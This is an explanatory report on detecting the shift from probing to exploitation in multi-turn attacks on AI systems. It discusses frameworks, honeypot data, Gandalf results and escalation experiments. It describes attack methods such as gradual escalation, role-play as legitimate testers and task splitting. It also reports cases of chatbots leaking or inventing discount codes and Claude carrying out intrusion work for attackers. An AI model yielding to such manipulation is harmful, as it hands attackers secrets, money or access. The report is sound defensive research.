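# Detecting when multi-turn attacks on AI systems shift from probing to exploitation

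## What multi-turn attacks are and what counts as the shift

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to get a forbidden output or action from an AI system over the course of a conversation, instead of with a single message. In the usual account, the attacker first learns how the system responds (probing) and then uses what the replies revealed (exploitation). A turn means one user message together with the system's reply, and a session means one continuous conversation. People who defend these systems want to know when a session passes from probing to exploitation, because an alarm well before that moment may flag an innocent user and one well after it comes too late to help.

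Most of these systems run on a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. To turn the model into a shop assistant, for example, a company puts a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and many companies add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks messages to or from the model.

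The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's user tries to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as its refusals. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the company that built the application. The attacker words the untrusted text so that the model follows it. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or may plant the text in a web page or document that the system will read later (indirect injection). Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, since a user who persuades a shop's AI assistant to ignore its system prompt is arguably doing both.

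NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Databases once had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by making the database treat user input strictly as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that there may never be such a fix for language models, because they only predict the next token and don't separate data from instructions. If engineers can't fix the underlying flaw, detecting attacks in progress becomes more important.

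### Why a filter that reads one message at a time misses the attack

The simplest guardrail checks each message alone and blocks it if it looks harmful. An attacker can get past it by never sending a message that looks harmful enough to block. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, defines a multi-turn jailbreak as a process in which an adversary advances a harmful intent across turns. The attack succeeds if a judge's score for the output reaches a set threshold within a fixed number of turns. This definition doesn't require any single message to look harmful. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites Crescendo, an attack method that uses a series of innocuous requests and reaches the harmful content only after the conversation has built up enough shared context. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, describe a mismatch between guardrails that operate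 on individual turns and attacks that unfold as trajectories.

In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026), detectors that saw one turn at a time scored an F1 of at most 0.26, even when a capable language model read the text, and they cut attack success by only 15%. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. A detector that saw three consecutive turns did better. These results are less surprising given that the researchers built their test conversations so that no single turn carried the signal. They show how badly a single-turn filter can fail, but not how often it fails on the attacks people actually mount.

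### An example: the discount code

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant whose system prompt contains a staff discount code. The assistant can talk about orders, prices and offers, but must not give customers the code. Here is an invented session of nine turns.

| Turn | What the user does | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the assistant can help with | Orders, returns, prices |
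| 2 | Asks whether the shop has any discounts | There is one code, for staff only |
| 3 | Asks for a discount anyway | A refusal, with the rule behind it |
| 4 | Asks what the assistant can discuss instead | Not the code itself, but how discounts work |
| 5 | Asks what a basket would cost a member of staff | The price, with 30% off |
| 6 | Asks how the shop makes up its codes | A word followed by the percentage |
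| 7 | Asks outright for the staff code | A refusal |
| 8 | Asks about the theme of the current staff offer | A description that includes the word |
| 9 | Asks for a sample staff receipt | A receipt with the full code on it |

Turns 1 to 4 are probing. By the end of them, the user has learned that the assistant guards the code as a whole but treats facts about the code as ordinary shop information. The user applies this from turn 5 on. Turns 5 and 6 are pivoting, which means that they steer toward the code without yet asking for it, and turns 7 to 9 are exploitation. A guardrail that judged each user message alone would probably stop only turn 7, the one exploitation turn that the assistant handled correctly without help.

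Something similar seems to have happened to a small British business. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a social media post saying that a customer spent an hour talking the firm's chatbot into a discount, pushed it up to 80%, and then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. According to the owner, as quoted by dev.ua, the customer first got the chatbot to show off its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and then pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount. It had no secret to leak, and the account is the owner's, but the customer's progression from testing an ability to exploiting it resembles the one in the table.

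### Five places to put the shift

Nobody observes intent directly, so it is hard to tell from a transcript when a user's intent changed. Most people would probably say the session in the table turned from probing to exploitation when the user decided to go after the code. Suppose the user was an ordinary bargain hunter who made that decision out of annoyance at the refusal in turn 3. The shift then falls at turn 4, which reads like a polite question. But the same transcript could come from a user who had planned everything in advance, in which case the intent never changed during the session and there is no shift to find. Even in the British case, it is the owner's interpretation of the chat that the customer was only pretending to be impressed.

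Researchers therefore tie the shift to something in the text. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, labels every turn as benign, pivoting (subtle steering toward adversarial territory) or adversarial (an overt harmful request, or compliance with one). Turn 5 is the first pivoting turn in the example under these labels. That turn is hard to label without hindsight, since a new employee might well ask what a basket costs at the staff rate. Labeling was easier for Kulkarni because a language model wrote the conversations on request and labeled the turns as it wrote them. Kulkarni found no pivoting labels in any existing benchmark of multi-turn attacks.

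The first openly adversarial turn is easier to agree on. In the example it is turn 7, where the user asks for a code that the assistant has already said is off limits. Kulkarni uses this event as the reference point for early warning, but its position varies widely between datasets. It came on average 81% of the way through the synthetic attacks, and about 26% of the way through adversarial conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats. Some of that gap surely reflects behaviour, as real users often skip the groundwork, but some comes from the method. The instructions for the synthetic attacks required a run of benign turns first, while an automatic moderation tool labelled the real chats by flagging single messages.

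Two further definitions are based on the model's replies. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the compliance point, which is the first turn at which most of a panel of safety classifiers flag the model's reply as harmful. That is turn 9, when the assistant prints the code. The earlier replies contain a price, a naming habit and the theme of an offer, but none of them looks like a leak on its own. An attack that fails has no compliance point.

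Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the closure turn as the first turn at which the replies together are enough to achieve the harmful goal. In the example, this is turn 8. By then the user has the percentage, the pattern and the word, and can type the code at the checkout. Turn 9 only saves some effort, so a monitor that waits for an obviously harmful reply is one turn late. A judge can also flag a reply before the closure turn. If the reply at turn 7 had included half the code, a strict judge would have flagged it, although the user would not yet have had a working code.

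Shen and colleagues stress that closure depends on what the assistant reveals. If the assistant had been vague at turn 6, the same nine questions would not have reached closure until turn 9. A monitor that reads only the user's messages could not distinguish the two sessions.

The choice of definition changes how good a detector looks. Suppose one raises its alarm at turn 7:

| Definition of the shift | Where it falls | The alarm at turn 7 comes |
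|---|---|---|
| Change of intent | Turn 4, or nowhere | 3 turns after it, if it happened |
| First pivoting turn | Turn 5 | 2 turns after it |
| First openly adversarial turn | Turn 7 | On the same turn |
| Closure turn | Turn 8 | 1 turn before it |
| Compliance point | Turn 9 | 2 turns before it |

Detection lead is the number of turns by which an alarm precedes a stated event. Lead figures are comparable only when they refer to the same event. This detector could truthfully be described as two turns early or two turns late, depending on the event used.

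### Harmless users probe too

Any shopper might send turns 1 to 4, and many harmless users push much harder. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in 2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. Over a quarter said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. Of these, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information. Many gave more than one reason. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

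Grosse and Ebert question whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may fit better. Their figures are self-reported, and "specific information" could cover some bad purposes, so the survey cannot establish the share of real attackers. Still, the results suggest that pushing back against a refusal is not unusual.

People who test language models more seriously have similar motives. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study, lists curiosity, fun and concern about risks. Some interviewees described games where the aim is, for example, to get a model to suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. In red teaming, testers use an attacker's methods to find a system's flaws. A red-team session can look exactly like an attack up to the last turn, and the only difference is that it is authorised.

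Attackers and harmless users can look alike even after the probing stage. Shen and colleagues observe that the same sequence of benign-looking turns can come from either, and in the example a new shop employee could plausibly send everything up to turn 6. A detector that fired at turn 3 would catch the attacker, but it would also flag every customer who asks twice for a discount.

### Three tasks that go by the name of detection

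Classifying a whole session means reading all nine turns and returning one verdict. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that the correct verdict depends on the dataset, because some datasets label every attempt as a jailbreak and others label only the attempts that succeed. If the user had given up after turn 7, the session would be an attack under the first rule and a safe conversation under the second.

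Raising an alarm during the session is harder because at turn 5 the detector can use only the first five turns. In Hu and colleagues' scheme, the detector computes a risk score after every turn and raises an alarm as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the alarm earlier but also flags more harmless sessions. Whether a late alarm or a false one is worse depends on what the system guards. A shop, for example, can probably tolerate a leaked discount code more easily than regularly cutting off its customers.

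The remaining task is to locate the shift afterwards. An investigator with the full transcript can use turn 9 to work out the purpose of turn 5, which no live monitor can do. Knowing where the shift occurred helps with repairing the assistant's instructions and labelling training data for live alarms. Statisticians look for a change point, the turn from which a session's measurements follow a different statistical pattern. The change point depends on what is measured, so it need not coincide with any of the five events above. If we measured how much of each turn concerns staff discounts, the pattern in the example would change at turn 2, when the reply first mentions the code. At that point, the user may only have wanted a cheaper pair of shoes.

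Doing well at one task is weak evidence of doing well at another. A classifier could label every session in a test set correctly by detecting replies like the one at turn 9. In live use, it would raise no alert until the code was on the screen, and it would not help an investigator find turn 5.

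## Stages in security frameworks and in recorded attacks

The idea that attackers probe a system before exploiting it comes from network security, where defenders used staged models of attacks long before they had to protect chatbots. Those models supplied much of the vocabulary now used for attacks on AI systems, but they differ on when probing happens, and records of real attacks only partly fit them.

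### The cyber kill chain, ATT&CK and ATLAS

In 2011, researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described the cyber kill chain, a model of how a determined group breaks into a computer network. The attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare a malicious file (weaponization) and send it to someone inside (delivery). The file uses a software flaw to run on the victim's machine (exploitation) and then installs a program that stays there (installation). The attackers control that program from outside (command and control) and use it to achieve their goal, such as copying documents (actions on objectives). Because the attackers need all seven stages to work, defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one of them, preferably an early one.

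Exploitation in this model is the moment the attacker gets in, and three stages follow it. In the discount-code session, exploitation meant the turns in which the user tried to get the code itself, which is closer to the last stage of the kill chain. People who borrow the word from network security can therefore easily use it to mean different moments.

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists attackers' goals, called tactics, and the techniques they use to achieve each one. The tactics have no fixed order, and attackers may return to earlier ones. ATT&CK separates what attackers learn about a target before they have access, which it calls reconnaissance, from what they learn once inside, such as which other machines are on the network, which it calls discovery. The 2011 chain has no separate stage for discovery.

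ATLAS, also from MITRE, applies the same format to attacks on AI systems and keeps both tactics. Reading a company's research papers to learn about its models is reconnaissance, while working out what a model's system prompt contains is discovery. Turns 1 to 4 of the discount-code session count as discovery because the user was already talking to the assistant. Nearly all probing within a conversation does too, since questioning a model requires access to it.

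### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) returns to a seven-stage chain. It uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that work like malware by manipulating the language model inside an application.

| Stage | What happens in an AI application |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the text the model works from (prompt injection) |
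| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions make the model examine which files, tools and other programs it can reach |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in stored documents or in the application's long-term memory |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker |
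| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other AI agents, programs or users |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data, a payment or control of a computer |

Reconnaissance is the third stage here but the first in the 2011 chain. Brodt and colleagues explain the change with the example of a compromised website. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may not know which application will read them, and so can't study that application in advance. The instructions therefore have to make the model examine its own surroundings and work out the next step, which it can do without the attacker's involvement.

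The phrase "from probing to exploitation" simplifies this order, in which the attacker exploits the model, probes the application, and then exploits whatever the probing found. When a model lists its files because of instructions in a web page, the injection has already worked, and so has any jailbreak it needed. A monitor that treats probing as an early warning would therefore be too late to stop the first exploitation, though it could still prevent the second.

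The discount-code session follows the older order. Its user got access by opening the chat window, learned the assistant's limits through polite questions, and only then tried to get the code. Much of the apparent conflict between the orders arises because attackers need different information at different stages. Finding out which requests a model refuses is useful before a jailbreak, and finding out which files it can open is useful afterwards. A long attack on a capable AI agent could easily include both kinds of probing, with a jailbreak in between.

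#### How many stages recorded attacks cross

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each involved. They report that at least 21 crossed four or more stages in the abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction. Their results table shows 22, of which 13 crossed four stages and nine crossed five. The count for 2025 and 2026 alone is 15. No attack reached six stages.

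| Period | Attacks coded | Crossed four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

Brodt and colleagues see steady growth in the number of stages and connect it with applications gaining more permissions and capabilities. The explanation makes sense, since an attack can't persist in memory if the product has none. But the trend rests on few cases. Most of the rise comes from comparing later years with three attacks in 2023, and the step from 7 of 12 to 15 of 21 is small. The cases are also prominent ones, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have some reason to show how far an attack can go.

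Only one of the 36 cases, a demonstration from August 2024, includes reconnaissance. The attack used an injected prompt to find out what the host application contained and choose the next step. Brodt and colleagues don't consider the stage mandatory, because attackers often prepare every step in advance for a particular application. In those cases the attacker presumably did the probing earlier, perhaps on a personal account with the same product. A monitor watching the victim's sessions would see exploitation with no probing before it.

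The collection is also a poor guide to attacks made through conversation, because only three of its 36 cases are coded as starting with a direct prompt or message. Most of the others came through tampered web pages, emails, documents or code. In one of the three, an attacker stole $47,000 in cryptocurrency from an AI agent called Freysa in November 2024, partly by posing as an administrator.

Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at once, so a stage in this scheme is not a period of time either. They offer the chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". A single email can contain the injection, the jailbreak and the final instruction. An attack can therefore cross four stages in one turn, with no change between turns for a change-point detector to find. Brodt and colleagues' review of defences goes from privilege escalation to persistence,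 with no heading for reconnaissance.

### Scans of exposed AI servers

Security companies record large-scale probing with honeypots, which are decoy servers put online to see who tries to get in. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Two internet addresses accounted for 80,469 of these sessions, or 88%, in eleven days starting on 28 December. Those sessions targeted at least 73 model endpoints (the addresses at which a server offers a model), covering every major model family. GreyNoise believes the people behind them were looking for badly configured servers that would let them use commercial models through someone else's account.

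The queries were innocuous. The most common was "hi", followed by a question about the number of US states, and thousands of messages were empty. GreyNoise thinks the operators chose them to identify which model was answering without setting off an alarm. The five most common queries add up to 88,570, so a typical session probably held only one or two. These sessions are contacts with a server rather than conversations, and they contain no later turn at which probing could shift to exploitation.

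GreyNoise concludes that the scans were building a list of targets for later attacks, because the two addresses had appeared in its data before, in attempts to exploit more than 200 known software flaws. That is plausible, but GreyNoise doesn't report that either address returned to attack a server it had found. The same logs contain a separate campaign, which tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers. GreyNoise says this campaign was probably run by security researchers or bug bounty hunters, although it was more intrusive than the greetings.

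Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, recorded similar scans from 22 February to 3 June 2026 on decoys for four kinds of AI server software. It describes three layers of discovery: checking that a server is running, identifying its model, and testing what the model can do, for instance by asking for its system prompt. About 60,000 requests from 235 addresses checked whether a server was running or which software version it used. About 31,000 more, from about 1,000 addresses, read the server's list of available models. Only 446 requests, from 57 addresses, prompted a model to say what it was.

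The number of requests falls at each step, but the number of addresses rises before it falls, and Zenity Labs doesn't follow individual sources from one kind of request to the next, so the counts don't show that sources moved through the steps in order. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of people involved, because two addresses sent about 44,000 requests between them. One sent a greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models, and the other sent about 23,000 requests across 31 models.

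Zenity Labs acknowledges that it could not verify anyone's intent and that researchers use the same techniques. It still suspects a malicious campaign, partly because threat-intelligence services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. It saw no end-to-end attack in this traffic.

Volume and breadth distinguish such scans from ordinary use. GreyNoise advises defenders to raise an alert on rapid requests to many models, which one customer in one conversation does not produce. Zenity Labs also lists short greetings sent to a chat endpoint as signs of reconnaissance. That rule works on a decoy, which nobody has a good reason to greet, but on a shop's assistant it would flag a large share of customers before they had asked about anything.

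### An espionage campaign with a human decision at the shift

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that did go on to exploitation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do most of the hacking. The AI system was the attackers' tool, and the networks they probed and exploited were those of the targeted organisations.

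Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators still decided whether to move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, approved the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and made the final choice of which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. The operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

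The shift to exploitation here came when the operator approved the use of the exploit, so it can be tied to a specific person and time. This isn't possible in most transcripts. However, Claude had already tested whether the exploit would work before that approval, and a strict observer might say exploitation began with the test.

The approval may also not have been visible in any single conversation with Claude. The attackers' software tracked the attack, managed the phase changes and collected results from many sessions. It broke the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. A monitor limited to one session might have detected a network scan or a password check, but not the decision that connected them.

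Before any of this, the operators had to persuade Claude to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said the work was defensive testing. This matches the order Brodt and colleagues describe, in which the attacker first overcomes the model's refusals and then starts reconnaissance, although here the reconnaissance was of outside networks.

Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection, and that the role-play had hidden the operation long enough for the campaign to get under way. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says it first detected suspicious activity, which later investigation identified as espionage. Working out the operation's full extent took another ten days. Nothing in either account suggests that the move from reconnaissance to exploitation led to the detection. The operation's pace, several requests per second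 at its peak, may have helped, but Anthropic doesn't say which signal it acted on. It has published no transcripts, so outsiders can't tell whether a detector looking for the shift would have caught the group sooner. Anthropic has since started prototyping systems for early detection of autonomous attacks.

### Gandalf, a game of extracting passwords

Gandalf is an online game, run by the AI security company Lakera, in which players try over multiple turns to get a model to reveal a password in its system prompt. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used the game to collect 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players over five weeks in October and November 2024. A session is one player's attempt at one level, and it ends when the player enters the right password or gives up. Sessions average 7.7 prompts.

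Each player got one of three OpenAI models at random and one of three settings: a general chatbot, a summarising tool or a chatbot restricted to talking about wizards. The levels differ in their defences, and the three middle ones came in random order. Players have to enter the password to move on, so the game records success directly and no judge has to decide whether a reply was harmful.

Pfister and colleagues report the mean number of prompts that successful players needed at each level. These are the figures for the general chatbot:

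| Level | Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| B | A short instruction to keep the password secret | 4.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| C1 | B plus a filter for certain words | 21.1 | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| C2 | B plus a second model that checks the exchange | 4.4 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| C3 | A long, detailed instruction | 28.2 | 35.4 | 33.9 |
| D | C1, C2 and C3 combined | 42.1 | No success | 86.6 |

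Attacks were generally longer against stronger defences, which helps a detector that needs several turns to detect an attack. However, the averages exclude players who gave up, and some are based on very few successes. In the summarising setting, for example, successful players beat level D on GPT-4o-mini in a mean of 2.0 prompts, against 46.6 for the supposedly easier C3. Players at level D were also a selected group, because they had already beaten all the middle levels.

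A long session doesn't necessarily have a long probing stage. Suppose a player asks for the password in 34 different ways and only the last one works. The first 33 were also attempts to get the password, and the player learned something about the defence from each. If the fifth had worked, it would have been the exploitation turn. The player may have been doing the same thing all along, even if the failures can be called probing in hindsight. In that case, only the outcome changed at turn 34. This kind of trial and error has no shift that a detector could find in advance.

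The game encourages this behaviour. Each level starts with a description that hints at the defence, so players need less probing, and a failed attempt carries no penalty. Someone attacking a deployed system has to discover its defences without help and may worry about losing their account, so they have more reason to approach the forbidden request slowly.

### Blocking a session after repeated flags

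The failed attempts are still useful to a defender. Pfister and colleagues tested a simple rule that ends a session after a set number of messages have been flagged, either by a filter or by the model's own refusal. The rule doesn't try to locate a shift from probing to exploitation.

The researchers selected successful sessions in which none of the three middle-level defences blocked the winning prompt. They then ran the earlier prompts from those sessions through the defences and counted the flags. With all the defences combined, ending a session at the third flag would have stopped 75% of these attacks. Since the winning prompt drew no flag, the third flag must have come at least one turn earlier.

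The researchers calculated the 75% figure afterwards, from sessions without such a rule. Players who knew that a third flag would lock them out would probably have chosen their words more carefully or started again under another name. The figure is therefore likely to be optimistic for a deployed rule, at least once attackers know the rule exists.

The effect on harmless users is harder to judge, because everyone who plays the game is trying to extract the password. Pfister and colleagues instead used single messages, with 1,000 general prompts from a public dataset and 60 harmless prompts that they wrote to resemble attacks, including questions about ciphers, spelling and password safety. With GPT-4 and the combined defence, the false positive rate per message was 1.9% on the general prompts and 26.3% on those resembling attacks.

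To get from messages to sessions, they assumed that harmless sessions are as long as the attackers' and that each message has the same independent chance of a flag. If that chance is *p* and a session has *L* messages, the probability of getting through with fewer than three flags is

(1 − *p*)^*L* + *L* · *p* · (1 − *p*)^(*L* − 1) + ½ · *L* · (*L* − 1) · *p*² · (1 − *p*)^(*L* − 2)

The three terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. For a session of eight messages, about the average in the game, the formula gives a 0.04% chance that the rule cuts off a user who sends general prompts, and a 35% chance for a user who sends only borderline prompts. At thirty messages, the chances rise to about 2% and 99%. A fixed limit on flags is therefore much more likely to cut off people who talk for a long time, even if their behaviour doesn't change. Counting only the flags within the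 last ten messages, say, would reduce that problem but would also let a patient attacker wait for old flags to expire.

Real flags are unlikely to be independent. Someone who asks one question about ciphers will often ask another, so false alarms should cluster in the sessions of particular users. In ordinary traffic, where flags are rare, this clustering would make three flags in one session more common than the formula predicts. The people who lost access would mostly be those with an unusual but legitimate interest, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on codes.

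Pfister and colleagues propose choosing the threshold by weighing security against usability. Their score is a weighted sum of the share of attackers who fail and the share of harmless sessions that are not blocked. With a weight of 0.6 on security and 0.4 on usability, the best threshold for the combined defence was two flags on the borderline prompts. A shop with many curious customers and little to lose would put more weight on usability and might well allow more flags.

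Counting flags works best against people who keep making requests that a defence recognises as attacks. In the discount-code session, the assistant refused twice, at turns 3 and 7. A two-flag rule would have ended the session at turn 7, one turn before the user knew enough to work out the code, but under a three-flag rule the user would still have had the receipt at turn 9.

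## Experiments on whether multi-turn attacks have distinct phases

A detector can find a shift from probing to exploitation only if the attack contains one. On one view, multi-turn attacks succeed because of how the attacker organises the turns, so a session should look different once the preparatory turns are done. Another view is that more turns mostly give the attacker more tries, and each try may look much like the last.

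### Single prompts and whole conversations

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published tests of 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report results for 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The attack success rate ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts, depending on the model, and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks. For eight models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, with some figures from SC Media:

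| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Multi-turn attacks usually succeeded more often than single-turn attacks. In an earlier Cisco study of eight downloadable models, multi-turn success rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. But in the newer tests, all three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones.

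These reversed gaps are surprising at first because an attacker with several turns could send the single prompts one after another. Extra turns therefore shouldn't lower the success rate unless an early refusal makes the model more careful. A more likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks. Cisco grouped its single prompts by template, such as paraphrase or impersonation, and its conversations by strategy, such as role-play or gradual escalation. A model can be weak against one set and strong against the other. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal", and we can't tell from the gap whether the extra turns helped because they were well organised or just because there were more of them.

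A single technique can also account for an average gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that make payments, compares single-turn and multi-turn versions of several kinds of attack. At three of its levels, where the model was the only safeguard, attacks with forged receipts caused 112 unauthorised transfers in 2,183 multi-turn attempts and 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts. False claims of authority caused 13 in 17,666 multi-turn attempts and 5 in 18,885 single-turn attempts. Reconnaissance caused none in either form. *APort Vault* covers only payments and does not claim that its results apply to multi-turn attacks as a whole.

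### Experiments that change how the turns are organised

*SoK* sorts 45 multi-turn attack methods by how they pursue a harmful aim. In dialogue escalation, earlier turns build a context in which the final request looks reasonable. In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same aim but plans or revises how to reach it. In trajectory branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to steer the others. In session splitting, each session handles a harmless-looking piece of the task and the attacker combines the results elsewhere, so a monitor has to link the sessions to see the aim. One method can use several of these. *SoK* tests only escalation and refinement because its researchers found no suitable implementations of the other two.

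One experiment used 100 harmful requests and gave the attacker up to ten turns. In the direct condition, the attacker simply made the request. In the retry condition, the attacker repeated it after each refusal with slightly different wording. In the escalation condition, the attacker used the foot-in-the-door method, starting with safe, related topics and gradually moving to more sensitive ones. A language model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if at least one reply was sufficiently harmful.

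| Target model | Direct request | Retries | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Retries scored 2 to 6 points higher than the direct request, and escalation scored 35 to 59 points higher than retries. This is good evidence against the claim that any conversation of similar length would work as well. It is weaker evidence against the claim that escalation succeeds because it gives the attacker many tries, since the retries were nearly identical and a real attacker would probably change approach after each refusal.

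Another experiment kept the number of preparatory turns fixed and varied how harmful they were. The turns either became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or covered a range of levels of harm in random order. Each session targeted one of the same 50 harmful questions.

| Target model | Steadily rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
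| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

*SoK* describes the rising order as the strongest on all seven models, but that order only tied with the mild order on both Vicuna models and with the random order on Mistral. Its six-point lead over the random order on Gemma amounts to three of the 50 questions. The rising order clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3.

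On the Vicuna models, random order ruined the attack, but repeating mild questions did not weaken it. The attack probably worked on these models because the early turns were not alarming, rather than because the questions escalated steadily. A harmful question after a run of mild ones is a sudden jump, which should be easier to detect than steady escalation.

*SoK* also varied how quickly attacks escalated over four steps. An even pace worked best, with an average final success rate of 90%, compared with 71% to 85% for uneven paces. The models differed greatly in when they failed. On Vicuna-7b, at least 98% of attacks succeeded at the first step under every schedule, so these sessions hardly had a preparatory stage. On Llama-3, the success rate under one schedule rose from 6% at the second step to 94% at the third. Whether a session has a clear turning point can therefore depend as much on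 the model as on the attacker.

None of this tests whether attackers benefit from learning how the model responds, which is the purpose of probing. The closest evidence in *SoK* comes from three versions of X-Teaming, an automated attacker, all limited to seven turns. The first followed a single fixed plan, the second chose among several plans according to earlier scores, and the third had a language model read the whole conversation and decide what to do next. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded on 54%, 64% and 82% of requests respectively, and they ranked in the same order on the other three models tested.

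Using a full reading of the conversation instead of scores added between 10 and 18 points. This fits the view that replies contain information worth probing for. But *SoK* acknowledges that the versions differed in several ways at once, and the language model may have planned better for reasons unrelated to what the replies revealed.

### Many turns as many tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

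1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, ten tries have about a 40% chance of at least one success. A ten-turn attack could therefore look eight times as effective as a single prompt even if the order of its turns made no difference. Scoring can inflate the success rate further. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEMA-Auto* that some attacks have an automated judge check every reply and stop at the first one it accepts. Because the judge's verdicts vary somewhat at random, some of those replies are accepted by chance.

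In *SoK*, plain repetition succeeded much less often than the formula predicts. Direct requests succeeded 5% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, so ten independent tries should have raised the success rate to 40%, but retrying raised it only to 9%. On GPT-4o, the formula predicts 72%, and the result was 18%. The models apparently refuse some requests almost regardless of how often the attacker rewords them.

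A more realistic curve therefore has a ceiling:

*S*(*k*) = *A* − *B* · exp(−*c* · *k*)

*S*(*k*) is the success rate after *k* tries. *A* is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited tries, *B* is how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and *c* sets how fast it rises. Suppose 60% of requests can ever succeed, so *A* and *B* are both 0.6, and *c* is 0.5. The success rate is then 24% after one try, 38% after two, 55% after five and nearly 60% after ten. Each extra try closes about 39% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so later tries add less.

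*SoK* found a similar pattern in ActorAttack, a method that approaches a request by several different routes. Success rose with diminishing gains as the number of routes increased from one to five. Removing the step-by-step reasoning within each route reduced success more than using fewer routes did, so the number of tries only partly explained the attack's success.

A flattening curve doesn't show that organisation is unimportant, either, because an attacker who runs a carefully organised conversation, fails and starts again would produce the same curve. A fair comparison would give single prompts as many tries as the conversation has turns, with as much variety between tries as between turns, and then check whether the conversation still did better.

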